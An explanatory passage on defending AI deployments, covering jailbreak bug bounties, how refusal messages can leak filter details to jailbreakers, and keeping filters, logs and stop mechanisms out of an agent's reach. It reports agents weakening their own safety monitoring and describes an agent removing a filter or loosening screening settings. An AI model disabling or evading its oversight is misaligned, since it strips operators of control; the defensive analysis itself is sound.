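A problem in a model's own behaviour led to a more extensive repair at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that some OpenAI staff were using internally. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't covered, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control. The two companies' announcements don't establish how many days each repair took, but OpenAI had to do much more than adjust a filter,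 and its staff had to work without the model in the meantime.

Bug bounties can help a company notice weaknesses sooner, because they pay people to report them instead of using them. Before the stricter protections took effect in 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak on an unreleased system. If a participant finds a weakness at that stage, the company can repair it before any customer is exposed. But a person who wants the forbidden answers has little reason to report how to get them, so a company also needs a way to deal with attacks it discovers after release. In its May 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic treats rapid response as a separate measure, alongside the classifiers, monitoring and bounty.

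Repairing the filter doesn't remove text that already got past it. If the shop saves conversations, the model could receive a harmful message again each time the customer continues the conversation containing it. Even a blocked message can come back this way if the software saves it before the check finishes. OpenAI therefore tells builders to add messages to the history only after the checks have passed. After a bypass, the shop would have to search its saved conversations, and any notes the assistant made from them, for the harmful text.

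### What does a refusal reveal?

When Azure's filter blocks a request, the shop's software receives an error that names the category of harm, according to Microsoft. Google Cloud's more detailed sample message for Model Armor lists harassment and dangerous content, the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks, and the settings that applied. Developers need this information to investigate false positives, but the shop can decide how much to pass on to customers.

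The woman with the exploded kettle would benefit from knowing that the filter had misclassified her complaint as violent content. Someone who asked for help with a weapon can already guess why the shop refused, so naming the topic tells him little. He would learn more from the name of the check that stopped him or a score showing whether each new wording came closer to passing, neither of which an honest customer needs.

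A sensible refusal might name the topic and offer a way to reach a person, while the system records the filter's name and score in its logs. Naming the topic is still a compromise, because a jailbreaker can learn which category his latest wording triggered.

Even a vaguely worded refusal shows that an attempt failed. Blocking itself can leak information, as it did with the XSS Auditor, which Sepez proposed removing.

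The shop could also change its response as refusals accumulate, for example by explaining the first and passing the conversation to an employee after the third. On the invented figures above, employees would handle about five more honest customers a day. Those customers would get help with whatever had triggered the filter, and a jailbreaker would get fewer chances to experiment.

### Keeping the controls out of the model's reach

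Logs and filters are of little use if the system they check can change them. An agent that edits software may change them without hostile intent. If the shop asked an agent to speed up its website, the agent might remove a filter that was slowing the site down. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

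Developers can train an agent to leave its monitor alone, but the monitor then depends on the good behaviour of the agent it is supposed to watch. Least privilege is more reliable. The agent's account should have no permission to change the filter, its threshold, the logs or the alarms, and any such change should need a person's approval.

Where a check runs affects how easily an agent can remove or weaken it. OpenAI's guardrails library runs inside the builder's own program, so an agent that can rewrite the program can also remove the checks. A filter on the provider's servers is harder to reach, but an agent may still be able to change its settings. Google Cloud lets an operator set a minimum level of screening for a whole project, but a request that specifies its own filter settings overrides that minimum. An agent that writes the requests may therefore be able to choose how strictly the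 platform screens them.

For the same reason, an agent should have no control over the means of stopping it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system for the company's research can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. But halting a model doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the shop's assistant has wrongly cancelled 30 orders, staff will need to restore them from a record that the assistant couldn't alter.
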